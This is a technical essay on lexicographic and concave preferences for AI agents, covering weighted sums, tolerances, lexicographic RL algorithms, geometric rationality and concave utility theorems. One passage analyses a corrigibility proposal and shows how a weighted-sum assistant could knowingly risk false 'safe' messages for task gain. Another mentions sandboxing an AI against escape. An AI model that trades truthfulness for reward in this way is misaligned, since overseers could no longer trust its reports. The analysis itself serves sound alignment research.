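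Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite process where every diagonal entry of Γ is below 1, a policy is best from every state if and only if it uses only actions that survive all the rounds. So there is always a best policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, as with a single reward. Constrained problems, which also violate independence, may have no such policy, and their best policy may depend on the starting state.

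However, the safety matrix has a 1 in its top left corner, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the safety case. The assumption that excludes it does matter for some other priorities. Suppose a robot's first priority is the chance that it ever delivers its parcel, and its second is a discounted reward of 1 for each step it spends charging at the depot. Delivering one step later always keeps the first entry at 1 and raises the second, but never delivering reduces the first to 0, so no policy is best.

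The proof can be repaired when the goal is to avoid disaster. Suppose the lowest achievable chance of disaster is 5% at the start and becomes 100% once a disaster happens. If the robot only takes actions that leave this figure unchanged on average, the chance of a disaster by any given step is at most 5%. All the surviving actions are therefore safe to combine, and the second round can go ahead as long as the second reward is discounted.

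### Replacing the ranking with a weight

A designer with a finite problem can often avoid vectors. In the table, routes that differ in risk differ by at least 0.001, and rewards lie between 0 and 100. If the robot maximises its reward minus w times the chance of a crash, any weight w above 100,000 ranks the routes correctly, because an extra 0.001 of risk then subtracts more than 100 and a higher reward can add at most 100.

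The weight doesn't reproduce the strict-priority ranking of mixtures. Compared with the footpath, a lottery that gives the canal path 99% of the time and the road 1% of the time adds 0.00001 to the risk and 15.45 to the reward. With w = 200,000, the added risk lowers the weighted score by only 2, so the weighted robot prefers the lottery, while a robot with strict priorities prefers the footpath. Both robots still choose the canal path, because the weighted score is linear in the probabilities and so no mixture scores higher than the best single route.

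The larger problem is that the smallest gap depends on the environment. If another city has two routes whose risks differ by 0.0001, a designer may need a weight above 1,000,000. No fixed weight works in every environment, because some environment always has a gap too small for it. Gaps can also shrink quickly as problems grow. A robot with 10 states and 4 actions has 1,048,576 deterministic policies that depend only on the state. If they all differ in risk, two of them differ by less than one in a million, and ranking them all correctly could take a weight above 100 million.

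Large weights also make learning harder. If the penalty for a crash is 100,000, a 0.1% error in estimating it is as large as the whole range of rewards. Estimating crashes and rewards separately avoids this.

Some designs that their creators call lexicographic are in fact weighted sums. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five ranked goals for an AI assistant that should accept correction and shutdown: deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, having little irreversible impact, and doing its task. The assistant maximises

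α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

where the weights decrease and also satisfy

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅.

B is the largest possible size of the task utility, and |c| corresponds to the smallest non-zero impact penalty. If B = 1 and |c| = 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. If B = 100 and |c| is still 0.1, the fourth weight must be more than 2,000 times the fifth. As with the robot's routes, the designer therefore has to know the range of the lower goal and the smallest gap in the higher one.

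Nayebi proves that, in a single-round game, an optimal assistant always waits for human approval and sends only true messages. A longer-run version of the result covers assistants that create other agents. But the assistant maximises a weighted sum of its goals, which is an ordinary utility function and satisfies the Archimedean axiom, so it will accept a small enough chance of breaking a higher-ranked goal in exchange for a gain on a lower-ranked one.

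Suppose a person approves an action only if the assistant says that it is safe, and the assistant is 99.9% sure that it is. The action is worth 1 if safe, −1 if not, and 0 if the person refuses. The truthfulness score is 1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise, so saying that the action is safe lowers the expected score by 0.002. With a weight of 22, that is a loss of 22 × 0.002 = 0.044, while the expected task utility rises by 0.998. If nothing else changes, the assistant says that the action is safe, and one time in a thousand its message is false. The theorem's claim about true messages therefore seems to hold only if the assistant can be certain which of its messages are true. An assistant with strict priorities would stay silent, which many users would like less.

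Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure when the assistant has learned its goals imperfectly. With the weights above, the bound is about 11 times the combined error in the learned utility and in planning. To guarantee a failure rate below 1%, the combined error would have to be below about 0.0009, on a utility scale that runs from −101 to 57. Larger weights can improve the bound, but they also magnify errors in the individual scores.

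A formula that combines ranked priorities into one number can also simply get their order wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a "lexicographic" reward for training a language model to propose scientific ideas. Each idea is scored on five primary yes-or-no checks, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If it passes at least four primary checks, its reward is the number of primary checks passed. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of checks passed. As printed, this formula can favour ideas that do worse on the primary checks. An idea that passes all five primary checks earns 5, while one that passes three primary and all four secondary checks earns 7. Multiplying the number of primary checks passed by 5 and adding the number of secondary checks passed would give the intended order, because one primary check would then outweigh all four secondary ones.

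In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) argues that traditional reinforcement learning, whose rewards are real numbers, will probably not produce an artificial general intelligence. Real numbers can't accurately measure structures in which some things are infinitely more valuable than others, and an artificial general intelligence should have no trouble with tasks whose rewards have this structure.

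The first step is sound, and the robot that refuses all risk of loss is an example. The second step is weaker, because what an agent can do may not be limited to what its reward signal can express. In any one finite task, putting a large enough weight on the higher-ranked reward gives the same best policy as ranking the rewards. An agent trained on real-valued rewards could also learn to follow an instruction that ranks its goals. Alexander himself suggests two changes to reinforcement learning that would remove the obstacle, so even on his view the problem is the choice of number system rather than learning from rewards.

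### Ties and tolerances

Ranked priorities are most useful when options tie on the first priority, but an agent that estimates risks will rarely find a tie. Suppose the canal path and the footpath each have exactly a 0.1% chance of a crash, and the robot simulates a million trips on each. Each route will have about 1,000 simulated crashes, but the two counts will match less than 1% of the time. Otherwise, the robot will choose the route that happened by chance to have fewer crashes, regardless of the reward.

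Exact ties may also be rare. If risk rises even slightly with speed, a robot that puts safety first chooses the lowest speed, whatever the reward. If every trip carries more risk than staying at the depot, it never leaves. Removing such an agent's lower priorities might almost never change its choices. It would also spend any amount of effort to reduce a risk from 0.1% to 0.0999%.

However, actions can tie exactly on some safety conditions. If a robot can't leave a warehouse, its chance of hitting a pedestrian outside is zero whichever shelf it visits first. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest keeping an AI system inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) as a possible first priority. If many actions carry no chance of escape, the system can choose among them by reward. They acknowledge that ranked objectives suit only goals that can't be traded off, which may be less common in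 practice.

This reply depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on the environment. AIXI, for example, gives some probability to hypotheses in which visiting the wrong shelf first leads to disaster. For an agent with such beliefs, few risks would be exactly zero, and exact ties would be unusual.

The obvious remedy is to treat near-ties as ties, but this can produce cycles. Suppose the robot ignores differences in risk of up to 0.1 percentage points:

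| Option | Chance of a crash | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10% | 10 |
| Y | 0.18% | 20 |
| Z | 0.26% | 30 |

X and Y count as equally safe, so the robot prefers Y to X because Y has the higher reward. Y and Z also count as equally safe, so it prefers Z to Y for the same reason. But X is safer than Z by 0.16 points, so it prefers X to Z. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

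We can avoid the circle by measuring the tolerance from the safest available option. The robot keeps every option within 0.1 points of the safest and, from those, picks the one with the highest reward. From all three options, it keeps X and Y and picks Y. But if X isn't available, it keeps Y and Z and picks Z. Adding X, which the robot doesn't choose, changes its choice from Z to Y, so no single ranking of the options produces both choices.

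Rounding every risk to a fixed grid would give a consistent ranking, but a tiny difference would be decisive whenever two risks fell on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Another option is to treat every risk below 0.1% as acceptable, which stops the robot from pursuing tiny reductions in risk. If the limit applies to the whole lottery, though, the problem becomes constrained and independence fails.

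### Algorithms for ranked rewards

Most planning algorithms for ranked objectives allow each objective to fall short of its best value by a set amount, called slack. In 2015, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib published a version of value iteration (solving the Bellman equation by repeated updates) for ranked rewards, and proved that it converges if each objective is allowed some slack. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses a similar method for runs of a fixed length. For each objective in turn, the algorithm keeps the actions whose expected cost is within ε of the lowest, and considers only those for the next objective.

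An objective in this method can be the total cost of a run or the highest cost at any one step. For the highest cost, the agent has to keep track of the highest cost so far, so the algorithm adds that number to the state. The number stays in the state even while the algorithm is optimising a total cost.

A small tolerance at each step can add up. If the robot may give up 0.001 of safety at every step, it could give up as much as 0.1 over 100 steps. If the run never ends and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted total is also limited to 0.001/(1−0.99) = 0.1. A designer who wants to limit the total loss therefore has to set the tolerance per step much lower than the total they will accept.

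Learning is harder than planning because the agent has to estimate its rewards from experience. In 2022, Joar Skalse and co-authors published a family of learning algorithms for ranked rewards and proved convergence results for them. Some of the algorithms compare the estimated values of all available actions, which works only with a limited list of actions. Others adjust the parameters of a policy directly, so they also work for continuous choices such as a steering angle.

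*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also adjusts the policy directly, but it handles priorities geometrically. For each objective i, it computes a gradient gᵢ, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises that objective fastest. It then chooses the update d closest to the gradient of the lowest-priority objective, subject to gᵢ·d ≥ 0 for every objective, so that to a first approximation no objective gets worse.

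Suppose a policy has two parameters, the safety gradient is (1, 0), and the reward gradient is (−1, 1). Following the reward gradient would reduce safety. The closest update that doesn't reduce safety is (0, 1), which raises the reward and leaves safety unchanged.

With three objectives, the algorithm's projection method finds this update in about 0.9 milliseconds on average, compared with 18 to 27 milliseconds for three general-purpose solvers. With 100 objectives, it is no faster than the fastest of them. If no useful update exists for the full list, the algorithm drops the lowest-priority objective and tries again. It also trains on a randomly chosen number of the top-priority objectives at each update, so that the agent doesn't neglect the higher ones early on.

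The method's guarantee of steady improvement is weak where priorities conflict. It covers only steps up to a multiple of gᵢ·d in size. In the example, the dot product of the safety gradient and the update is (1, 0)·(0, 1) = 0, so the largest step the guarantee allows is zero. Any larger step could reduce safety slightly through effects that the first-order approximation ignores.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated map, where an agent had to stay within the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. They compared it with LPPO, one of the 2022 algorithms, and LPA, from 2024. The table gives average scores over ten runs of a million training steps each. Higher scores are better, and an obstacle score of 0 means no collisions.

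| Method | Boundary | Obstacle | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG, without random choice of priorities | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method avoided the obstacle. But a strict lexicographic ranking of these averages puts it last, because it scored 98 on the first priority and the others scored 100. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing 2 points to random exploration and count the boundary task as complete for all four methods. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies on a tolerance, even though they set the algorithm's own tolerances to zero.

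The same thing happened in a harder test, where a simulated humanoid's priorities were, in order, to stay upright, move forward and save energy. Over five runs, the ranked method averaged 108 for forward movement, compared with 62 for PPO, a standard algorithm that maximised a weighted sum of the same rewards. The ranked method also used less energy, at 16 compared with 27. On staying upright, the first priority, PPO averaged 571 and the ranked method 543. The scores varied enough between runs that this gap could be due to chance, but a strict ranking of the averages would favour PPO.

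## Preferences that favour mixing, and when a concave function represents them

An agent with ranked priorities satisfies independence but not continuity. The host with two guests has continuous preferences that violate independence, because the host prefers a coin flip between steak and chicken to serving either dish for certain. Scott Garrabrant thinks such preferences can be reasonable, and that independence is therefore the axiom to give up.

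### Geometric rationality

Suppose an agent's choices have to serve several utility functions, each of which scores outcomes from 0 to 1. The functions could belong to different people, or to different things that one person cares about. Garrabrant calls the agent geometrically rational if it ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of their expected utilities under these functions. For two functions with equal weight, the valuation is

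V(A) = √(E₁(A) × E₂(A)),

where E₁(A) and E₂(A) are the expected utilities of lottery A under each function. Expected utility is the special case with only one function.

If two people want different outcomes, each scores their own favourite 1 and the other's 0. A lottery that gives the first person's favourite with probability p is worth √(p(1−p)). This value is 0 when either outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of ½ at a fair coin flip.

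The host's rule, the smaller of p and 1−p, ranks these lotteries in the same order as the geometric mean, because both increase as the odds get closer to even. The rules can disagree if there is a third dish, which one guest rates 1 and the other 0.3. Both rules give the coin flip 0.5, but the host's rule gives the third dish 0.3 and ranks it below the coin flip, while the geometric mean gives it √0.3, or about 0.55, and ranks it above.

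Garrabrant's main example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, in which case they will move there. The following utilities fit the story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

If California were impossible, the couple would choose Boston, which is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45, over Atlanta, which is worth √0.1 ≈ 0.32. But they prefer Atlanta as a fallback in case the California offer doesn't come. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.82, for a geometric mean of 0.70. With Boston, they get 0.5 and 0.88, for a mean of 0.66. Bob already does well in the likely case, so it seems fair to give Alice her preferred city in the unlikely one. The couple's preference between Atlanta and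 Boston reverses when they mix each with California, which violates independence. To follow their plan, they also have to stick to Atlanta after learning that there is no offer. Whether someone could exploit them as a result is a question for later.

One reader objected that independence would hold if the outcomes were described more fully, for example as "Atlanta after no offer". This isn't enough, because the couple's choice depends on how likely the offer was. If the chance of an offer had been 1%, they would choose Boston as the fallback. The description would have to include the odds too, and independence would then rule out very little.

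Another critic objected that Bob could compensate Alice with money, which might leave both better off than the fair plan. Garrabrant agrees that a couple who can freely transfer utility should maximise the sum of their utilities, and says he chose a decision too large for compensation to be easy. The critic also cited a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If each person and the group all satisfy the vNM axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Under a weighted sum, a coin flip is never better than both of its results. The couple therefore can't have both this kind of fairness and independence, but the theorem doesn't show which one they should give up.

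AI systems that merge could face the same problem. In an older example by Wei Dai, one system wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. A merged system that maximised the sum of the two utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, so the system with the other goal would refuse to merge. The two could instead toss a coin and build a successor with the winner's goal. That successor could satisfy independence, but the pair's decision to toss the coin would violate it.

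Two similar-sounding proposals don't involve a preference for mixing. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* takes the geometric mean over a lottery's outcomes instead of over people. Maximising this mean is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of utility, so it satisfies independence if every outcome has positive utility. If some outcome has utility 0, any chance of it makes the lottery worth 0, and continuity fails. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AI systems to prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Their utility would be concave in money, and Forethought notes in a reply to a reader that this is compatible with maximising expected utility.

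### The concave utility question

In a forum post, the *concave utility question*, Garrabrant looked for axioms that would do for concave valuations what the vNM axioms do for linear ones. His axioms A1 to A3 are completeness, transitivity and solvability. In place of independence, he proposed two weaker conditions:

- A4: if A ≽ B, then pA + (1−p)B ≽ B for every p between 0 and 1.
- A5: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)B ≻ B for every p above 0.

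Economists call A4 convexity. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) explains that a ranking with a numerical valuation is convex exactly when the valuation is quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture is never worth less than the worse of its parts. A5 adds that moving any part of the way towards something better is an improvement. Every concave valuation satisfies both conditions, because it rates a mixture at least as high as the weighted average of its parts' values.

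James Payor's example shows that A4 isn't enough to guarantee a concave valuation. Suppose an agent is indifferent between all chances of winning up to ½, and prefers higher chances above that. A concave valuation would have to rate a chance of ½ at least halfway between no chance and a sure win, but the agent rates it the same as no chance. A5 rules out this ranking.

Garrabrant asked six questions about what these axioms imply. The last question uses density, which means that for any two lotteries that don't tie, some third lottery ranks strictly between them.

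| | Assumptions | Is there always a valuation of this kind? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | A1–A5 | Continuous and concave | No |
| Q2 | A1–A4 | Continuous and quasi-concave | No |
| Q3 | A continuous, quasi-concave valuation exists, and A5 | Continuous and concave | No |
| Q4 | A1–A5 | Concave | No |
| Q5 | A1–A4 | Quasi-concave | Yes, with finitely many outcomes |
| Q6 | A1–A3, A5 and density | Continuous and concave | No |

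In Mennen's ranking, one sure outcome is worse than every other lottery, and all the other lotteries tie. This ranking answers Q1 and Q2. Any valuation that represents it must be discontinuous but can still be concave, so Garrabrant asked Q4 without requiring continuity.

Q6 omits A4 because the other assumptions imply it. Suppose A ≽ B but some mixture C of the two is worse than B. By density and solvability, there is a lottery D on the segment between B and C with B ≻ D ≻ C. Then A ≻ D, and C lies between A and D, so A5 implies that C ≻ D, which contradicts D ≻ C.

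### Eisenstat's theorem

Sam Eisenstat answered Q5 by proving that, with finitely many outcomes, every ranking that satisfies A1 to A4 has a quasi-concave valuation. His proof first finds a worst and a best lottery.

To find a worst lottery, it is enough to compare the sure outcomes. By A4, a mixture is at least as good as the worse of its parts. Every lottery is a mixture of sure outcomes, so no lottery is worse than the worst sure outcome.

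Proving that a best lottery exists is harder, because a sequence of lotteries might converge to a worse one. The set of lotteries is compact, so it contains a lottery B such that, for every A, there are lotteries at least as good as A arbitrarily close to B. If no other lottery is best, then B is. For any A that isn't best, there is some A′ ≻ A. We can then pick lotteries C₁, C₂, … that are all at least as good as A′ and converge to B.

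These lotteries may approach B along a curve, and solvability applies only to segments, so Eisenstat uses A4 to replace the curve with a segment. Some finite set of the Cₙ spans the same line, plane or larger space as the whole sequence. Let D be the average of that set. By A4, every mixture of the lotteries in the set is at least as good as A′, and these mixtures include a small ball around D within that space. If Cₙ is very close to B, mixing in a little of the right lottery from the ball gives a lottery on the segment from B to D, still very near B. By A4 again, this lottery is at least as good as A′, and so is everything between it and D. Since we can find such lotteries arbitrarily close to B, every lottery on the segment is at least as good as A′, except perhaps B.

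If B were worse than A, solvability would require some lottery on this segment to be exactly as good as A. But none would be, because B would be worse than A and all the others are better. B is therefore at least as good as A.

The rest of the proof resembles the one for the vNM theorem. We consider the segment from a worst lottery W to a best lottery T. Lotteries never get worse along it, because a lottery worse than an earlier one would be a mixture of that one and T but worse than both, which A4 rules out. By solvability, every lottery ties with some point on the segment, and we define its value as the weight on T at that point. If it ties with a whole stretch, we use the midpoint. This valuation represents the ranking, and A4 makes it quasi-concave, but without independence it need not be linear.

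For the two people with different favourites, T is the fair coin flip, and either sure outcome can serve as W. The lottery with p = 0.2 ranks equally with a 40% chance of the coin flip and a 60% chance of the second person's favourite, so its value is 0.4. The value of any such lottery is twice the smaller of p and 1−p, which is the host's valuation on a different scale.

Eisenstat notes that with infinitely many outcomes, the values may need an ordering longer than the real line. A form of continuity can prevent this. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) cites a classical result of Rader's. With the order of preference reversed, that result implies that a ranking has a numerical valuation if the lotteries at least as good as any given one always form a closed set and the space satisfies a countability condition. If the ranking is also convex, the valuation is quasi-concave.

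### A continuous ranking with no concave valuation

Garrabrant answered Q3, Q4 and Q6 himself with the valuation ½ − (p−⅓)³(p−⅔) for lotteries over two outcomes. A variant with its peak at ½ is easier to check:

u(p) = ½ + 4(2p − ½)³ for p ≤ ½,

u(p) = 2(1 − p) for p ≥ ½.

It rises continuously from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = ½, then falls in a straight line to 0 at p = 1. Since it always rises before the peak and falls after it, the ranking satisfies A1 to A5, density and even topological continuity.

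Any other valuation for the same ranking has the form V(p) = f(u(p)), where f is strictly increasing. Suppose V is concave. To the right of the peak, u is linear in p, so f must be concave too. A concave function has finite slopes at any point inside its domain, so near u = ½, f changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in u. At p = ¼, moving a distance h changes u by only 32h³, so both u and V have zero slope there. A concave function reaches its maximum wherever its slope is zero, but V(½) is greater than V(¼), so no valuation for this ranking is concave.

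The lotteries p = 0.25 and p = 0.75 tie, and so do p = 0.26 and p = 0.749984. A step of 0.01 from p = 0.25 towards the peak therefore raises V by the same amount, d, as a step of 0.000016 from p = 0.75. If V is concave, each step towards the peak adds no more than an earlier step of the same length. V then rises by at most 25d between p = 0.25 and the peak, and by at least 15,625d between p = 1 and p = 0.75. The rise from p = 0.75 to the peak is therefore at most 1/625 of the rise from p = 1 to p = 0.75. Starting with a step of 0.001 instead of 0.01 lowers this limit to 1/62,500, and smaller steps push it towards zero.

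An infinitely small increase in utility would meet all these limits. *Non-standard concave utility functions* (Kannai, 1992) shows that every reasonable convex ranking has a concave utility function if utility values can include infinitely small numbers. Here, we can keep u where it is at most ½ and replace it with ½ + ε∛(u − ½) where it is greater than ½, where ε is infinitely small.

No finite list of comparisons could reveal the problem. We can fit a concave valuation to any finite set of lotteries from this ranking by starting at the best and making each drop in value much larger than the one before. Kannai's *Remarks concerning concave utility functions on finite sets* (2005) gives a direct construction for convex preferences in general. Rockafellar notes in *Variational Analysis of Preference Relations and Their Utility Representations* (2022) that concave utility is always enough to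 model preferences observed through discrete experiments. So a researcher who fits a concave function to an agent's choices may be assuming something about its full ranking that the choices can't show.

The difference matters for optimisation because a program that follows the slope of u upwards can stop at p = ¼, where the slope is zero, even though p = ½ is better. This can't happen with a concave function, which is one reason Rockafellar calls concavity far more advantageous than quasi-concavity for numerical work.

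### Which rankings have a concave valuation

Bruno de Finetti studied in 1949 which quasi-concave functions can be made concave by an increasing change of scale, and Werner Fenchel posed the question again in 1953. Rockafellar describes a 1977 paper by Kannai as the most definitive treatment. *Concavifying the Quasiconcave* (Connell and Rasmusen, 2017) gives a complete answer without assuming that the function is smooth. The answer depends on how regular the function is near each point. An earlier working paper by Connell and Rasmusen shows that any quasi-concave function has arbitrarily close approximations that can be made concave.

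With three or more outcomes, a ranking can fail for a different reason. Suppose a robot repeats jobs indefinitely and ranks lotteries over jobs by expected reward divided by expected hours, which is its long-run reward per hour. A four-hour job with a reward of 3 yields 0.75 per hour, so it ranks above a one-hour job with a reward of 0.7. Mixing each half and half with a one-hour job that has a reward of 2 reverses the ranking. The long job's mixture yields 5/5 = 1 per hour, and the short job's yields 2.7/2 = 1.35, because the long job takes up time that the robot could spend on the job with a reward of 2.

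This robot violates independence but never strictly prefers a mixture to both of its parts. Its tied lotteries form straight lines, as they do under expected utility, but the lines aren't parallel. In 2013, the economist Philip Reny published a short proof that no change of scale can make a utility function with such lines concave, citing an earlier paper, *A Class of Convex Preferences Without Concave Representation*.

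The lines of tied lotteries fan out, so the same small step towards better lotteries crosses more of them at the crowded end than at the spread-out end, and V rises faster there. If V were concave, the plane tangent to it at the spread-out end of a line would be at least as high as V everywhere, and equal to V all along that line. Since the plane has the same slope everywhere, V could then rise no faster at the crowded end than at the spread-out end, so V cannot be concave.

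When concave valuations exist, one may be the least concave, meaning that every other is a concave function of it. For the two people with different favourites, the least concave valuation is the smaller of p and 1−p. Any two least concave valuations are concave functions of each other, so they can differ only in zero point and scale. A least concave valuation is therefore as informative as a vNM utility function, even though independence fails. Rockafellar proves that a least concave utility exists on any closed and bounded region of strictly positive amounts of goods, if preferences are smooth enough and their tie surfaces are reliably curved. He also assumes that more of every good is always better, which has no direct counterpart for lotteries.

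Garrabrant doubted that simple axioms could guarantee concavity, because concavity seemed to need more structure than a ranking has. Keeping part of independence could provide that structure. In a 2002 paper on worst-case preferences, Fabio Maccheroni assumed that there is a best sure outcome and that independence holds for mixtures with it. Corrao and colleagues use this condition to extend a single convex tie curve to a whole concave valuation. However, under these assumptions no mixture is better than the best sure outcome, so an agent that can choose that outcome has no reason to mix.

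The same scaling argument works if independence holds for mixtures with a worst outcome Z, and this version allows a mixture to be better than every sure outcome. Give Z the value 0. Mixing a lottery half and half with Z then halves its value. Suppose F is worth 0.2 and G 0.6. A lottery with a one-third chance of G and a two-thirds chance of Z is worth 0.2, the same as F, so by A4 any mixture of that lottery with F is worth at least 0.2. If F has weight ¼, the mixture gives F and G probability ¼ each and Z probability ½. This is an even mixture of F and G, mixed half and half with Z, so the even mixture is worth at least twice 0.2, which is 0.4, the average of the values of F and G. Together with A1 to A5, independence for mixtures with Z guarantees a concave valuation. A geometrically rational agent satisfies this condition if some outcome gives everyone zero utility, because halving everyone's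 expected utility halves the geometric mean.

We could let the agent compare improvements as well as lotteries. Franz Alt's theory of utility relies on such comparisons, and *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (2021) uses it to study when a concave function can represent preferences. If moving halfway from B to A is always at least as large an improvement as moving the rest of the way, a continuous valuation that measures improvements correctly is concave.

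### Concave valuations as worst cases

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, and the pointwise minimum of linear functions is concave. An agent that scores each lottery by its lowest expected utility across a set of utility functions therefore has a concave valuation. The host's set contains one utility function for each guest.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser can also have such a valuation if an opponent moves after it. Suppose a robot carrying a parcel takes the road with probability p and the canal path otherwise, and a thief who knows p waits on one of them. The thief chooses the likelier route, so the probability that the parcel gets through is the smaller of p and 1−p. The robot should randomise, even though it has no interest in fairness.

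Mark Machina studied the reverse case in 1984, in which the agent itself chooses a lottery and then an action before learning the outcome. It values a lottery at the highest expected utility its available actions can give, and this value is convex in the probabilities. Such an agent never strictly prefers a mixture to both of the lotteries being mixed, because mixing makes it harder to prepare for the outcome.

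The geometric mean also has a worst-case form. For every positive number k,

√(p(1−p)) ≤ ½(kp + (1−p)/k),

and the two sides are equal when k = √((1−p)/p). The right side is an expected utility that gives the first person's favourite k/2 and the second person's 1/(2k). At p = ¼, these utilities are about 0.87 and 0.29. The couple therefore acts like a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with three times as much weight on the person who has the smaller chance.

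At p = 0 the valuation is 0, but the right side is 1/(2k), which approaches 0 as k grows without reaching it. The value is therefore an infimum of the expected utilities, and no single utility function in the set is the worst case. For the couple, this is easily fixed by using the host's valuation, which ranks the lotteries in the same order and is a true minimum.

Corrao and colleagues show that a change of scale can't always fix it. Their example uses the best outcome and two others, X and Y. The triangle of lotteries has the best outcome at a right-angled corner, with the chance of X along one edge and the chance of Y along the other. A circle touches both edges, and its far arc is a curve of tied lotteries, each worth −1. The other tie curves are scaled copies of this arc. They call the shape a "snowcone". The valuation is continuous and concave, and it satisfies independence for mixtures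 with the best outcome.

Suppose the circle has a radius of 0.2, so that it touches one edge at the lottery with a 20% chance of X and an 80% chance of the best outcome. A utility function that was the worst case for this lottery could not give a lower score to any lottery that is at least as good. The tie curve is tangent to the edge at this point, so the function would have to be constant along that edge. It would then give the best outcome the same score as this lottery, but the agent strictly prefers the best outcome. The argument depends only on the shape of the tie curve, so no other valuation for this ranking is a minimum either.

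In this example, the value rises infinitely steeply as we start to move away from the edge. Moving 0.1% of probability from the best outcome to Y raises the value from −1 to about −0.905, a gain of 95 per unit of probability. Moving only 0.001% gives a gain of about 995 per unit.

This example contradicts theorems published by Maccheroni and by Machina, whose version is the mirror image for convex functions. Corrao and colleagues prove the correct result, that a valuation is an infimum of expected utilities if and only if it is concave and upper semicontinuous. With finitely many outcomes, these two conditions are equivalent to being concave and continuous. For any number above a lottery's value, some plane lies above the valuation everywhere and passes below that number at the lottery. At the edge of the triangle, these planes may have to get steeper without limit as the number approaches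 the lottery's value. In the interior, where every outcome has a positive probability, a concave valuation always has a tangent plane, so the minimum exists.

### Local utility

Machina's idea of a local utility function, from a 1982 paper, lets us apply expected utility theory to agents that violate independence. Near any lottery F, a smooth valuation is approximately linear in the probabilities:

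V(G) ≈ V(F) + Σ w(x)(G(x) − F(x)).

The function w acts as a utility function for small changes from F. Under expected utility it is the same at every lottery, but otherwise it can vary with F. For the couple at p = ¼, it assigns 0.87 to the first person's favourite and 0.29 to the second person's, the same numbers as in the worst-case formula, and at p = ¾ the two values are swapped.

Machina showed that some results from expected utility theory still hold for local utility functions. For example, an agent with a smooth valuation dislikes every spread in its wealth that leaves the average unchanged if and only if all its local utility functions are concave in wealth. An agent can therefore be risk averse about money without satisfying independence.

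Corrao and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a local utility function at F must give F an expected utility equal to V(F) and every other lottery G an expected utility of at least V(G). They show that a valuation has a local utility function at every lottery exactly when it is a minimum of expected utilities. They know of no simple axioms equivalent to this property, although several sets of stronger axioms imply it.

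This definition gives a test for a best lottery. If F has the highest expected utility under a local utility function at F, then no lottery is better than F. For any lottery G, V(G) is at most G's expected utility under that function, which is at most F's, which equals V(F). At the fair coin flip, the couple's local utility function gives both outcomes ½, so all lotteries tie under it and the coin flip passes the test. At p = ¼, the local utility function favours the first person's outcome, so the coin flip scores higher than the current lottery. Maximising that function would lead to p = 1, which is worth 0, so an agent that uses it has to move in small steps and recalculate the function after each one.

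The test requires the stricter definition. The valuation u has a flat point at p = ¼, where Machina's approximation gives both outcomes the same utility. This makes p = ¼ appear to be best when it isn't.

It also requires a local utility function, which may not exist at a sure outcome. Entropy, a common measure of how spread out a lottery is, equals −Σ F(x) log F(x) and is concave. Its local utility for an outcome is −log F(x), which is infinite when the outcome has probability zero. A program that optimises such a valuation by following its local utility can't start from a sure outcome, but it can start from any lottery that gives every outcome some chance. In an earlier version of their note, Corrao and colleagues said that their example also contradicted a 2019 theorem by Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica about measures of uncertainty. In the later version, they point out that the theorem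 allows infinite values.

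## Optimising a concave function of state visits

For an agent that acts over time, the nearest counterpart to the previous section's lotteries is its occupancy measure d, the expected share of discounted time that it spends on each state-action pair. The ordinary reward objective is linear in these shares, but some goals concern how the agent distributes its time. An operator may want a robot to spread its visits evenly over a building, or to divide its time as a skilled driver would. Concave-utility reinforcement learning, or convex reinforcement learning, handles such goals by maximising F(d) for some concave function F.

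### The set of possible occupancy measures

The agent can't choose its shares freely, because it has to travel between states. For every state s, the occupancy measure of any policy satisfies

Σ d(s, a) = (1−γ)P₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where the first sum runs over actions, the second over state-action pairs, and P₀(s) is the chance of starting in s. The left side is the share of time spent in s, and the right side adds up the ways of getting there. For the delivery robot that always rides out from its depot, the equation is d = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × d, which gives 0.122 as before.

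These equations are linear, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them to describe the set of occupancy measures as a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. Any point d in the polytope is produced by a policy that takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the sum of d(s, a′) over all actions a′. In states the agent never visits, the policy can take any action.

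The polytope is closed and bounded, so a continuous F has a best occupancy measure. If F is also concave, every local optimum is global. The agent needs no memory to reach the optimum, because the policy we recover from d depends only on the current state.

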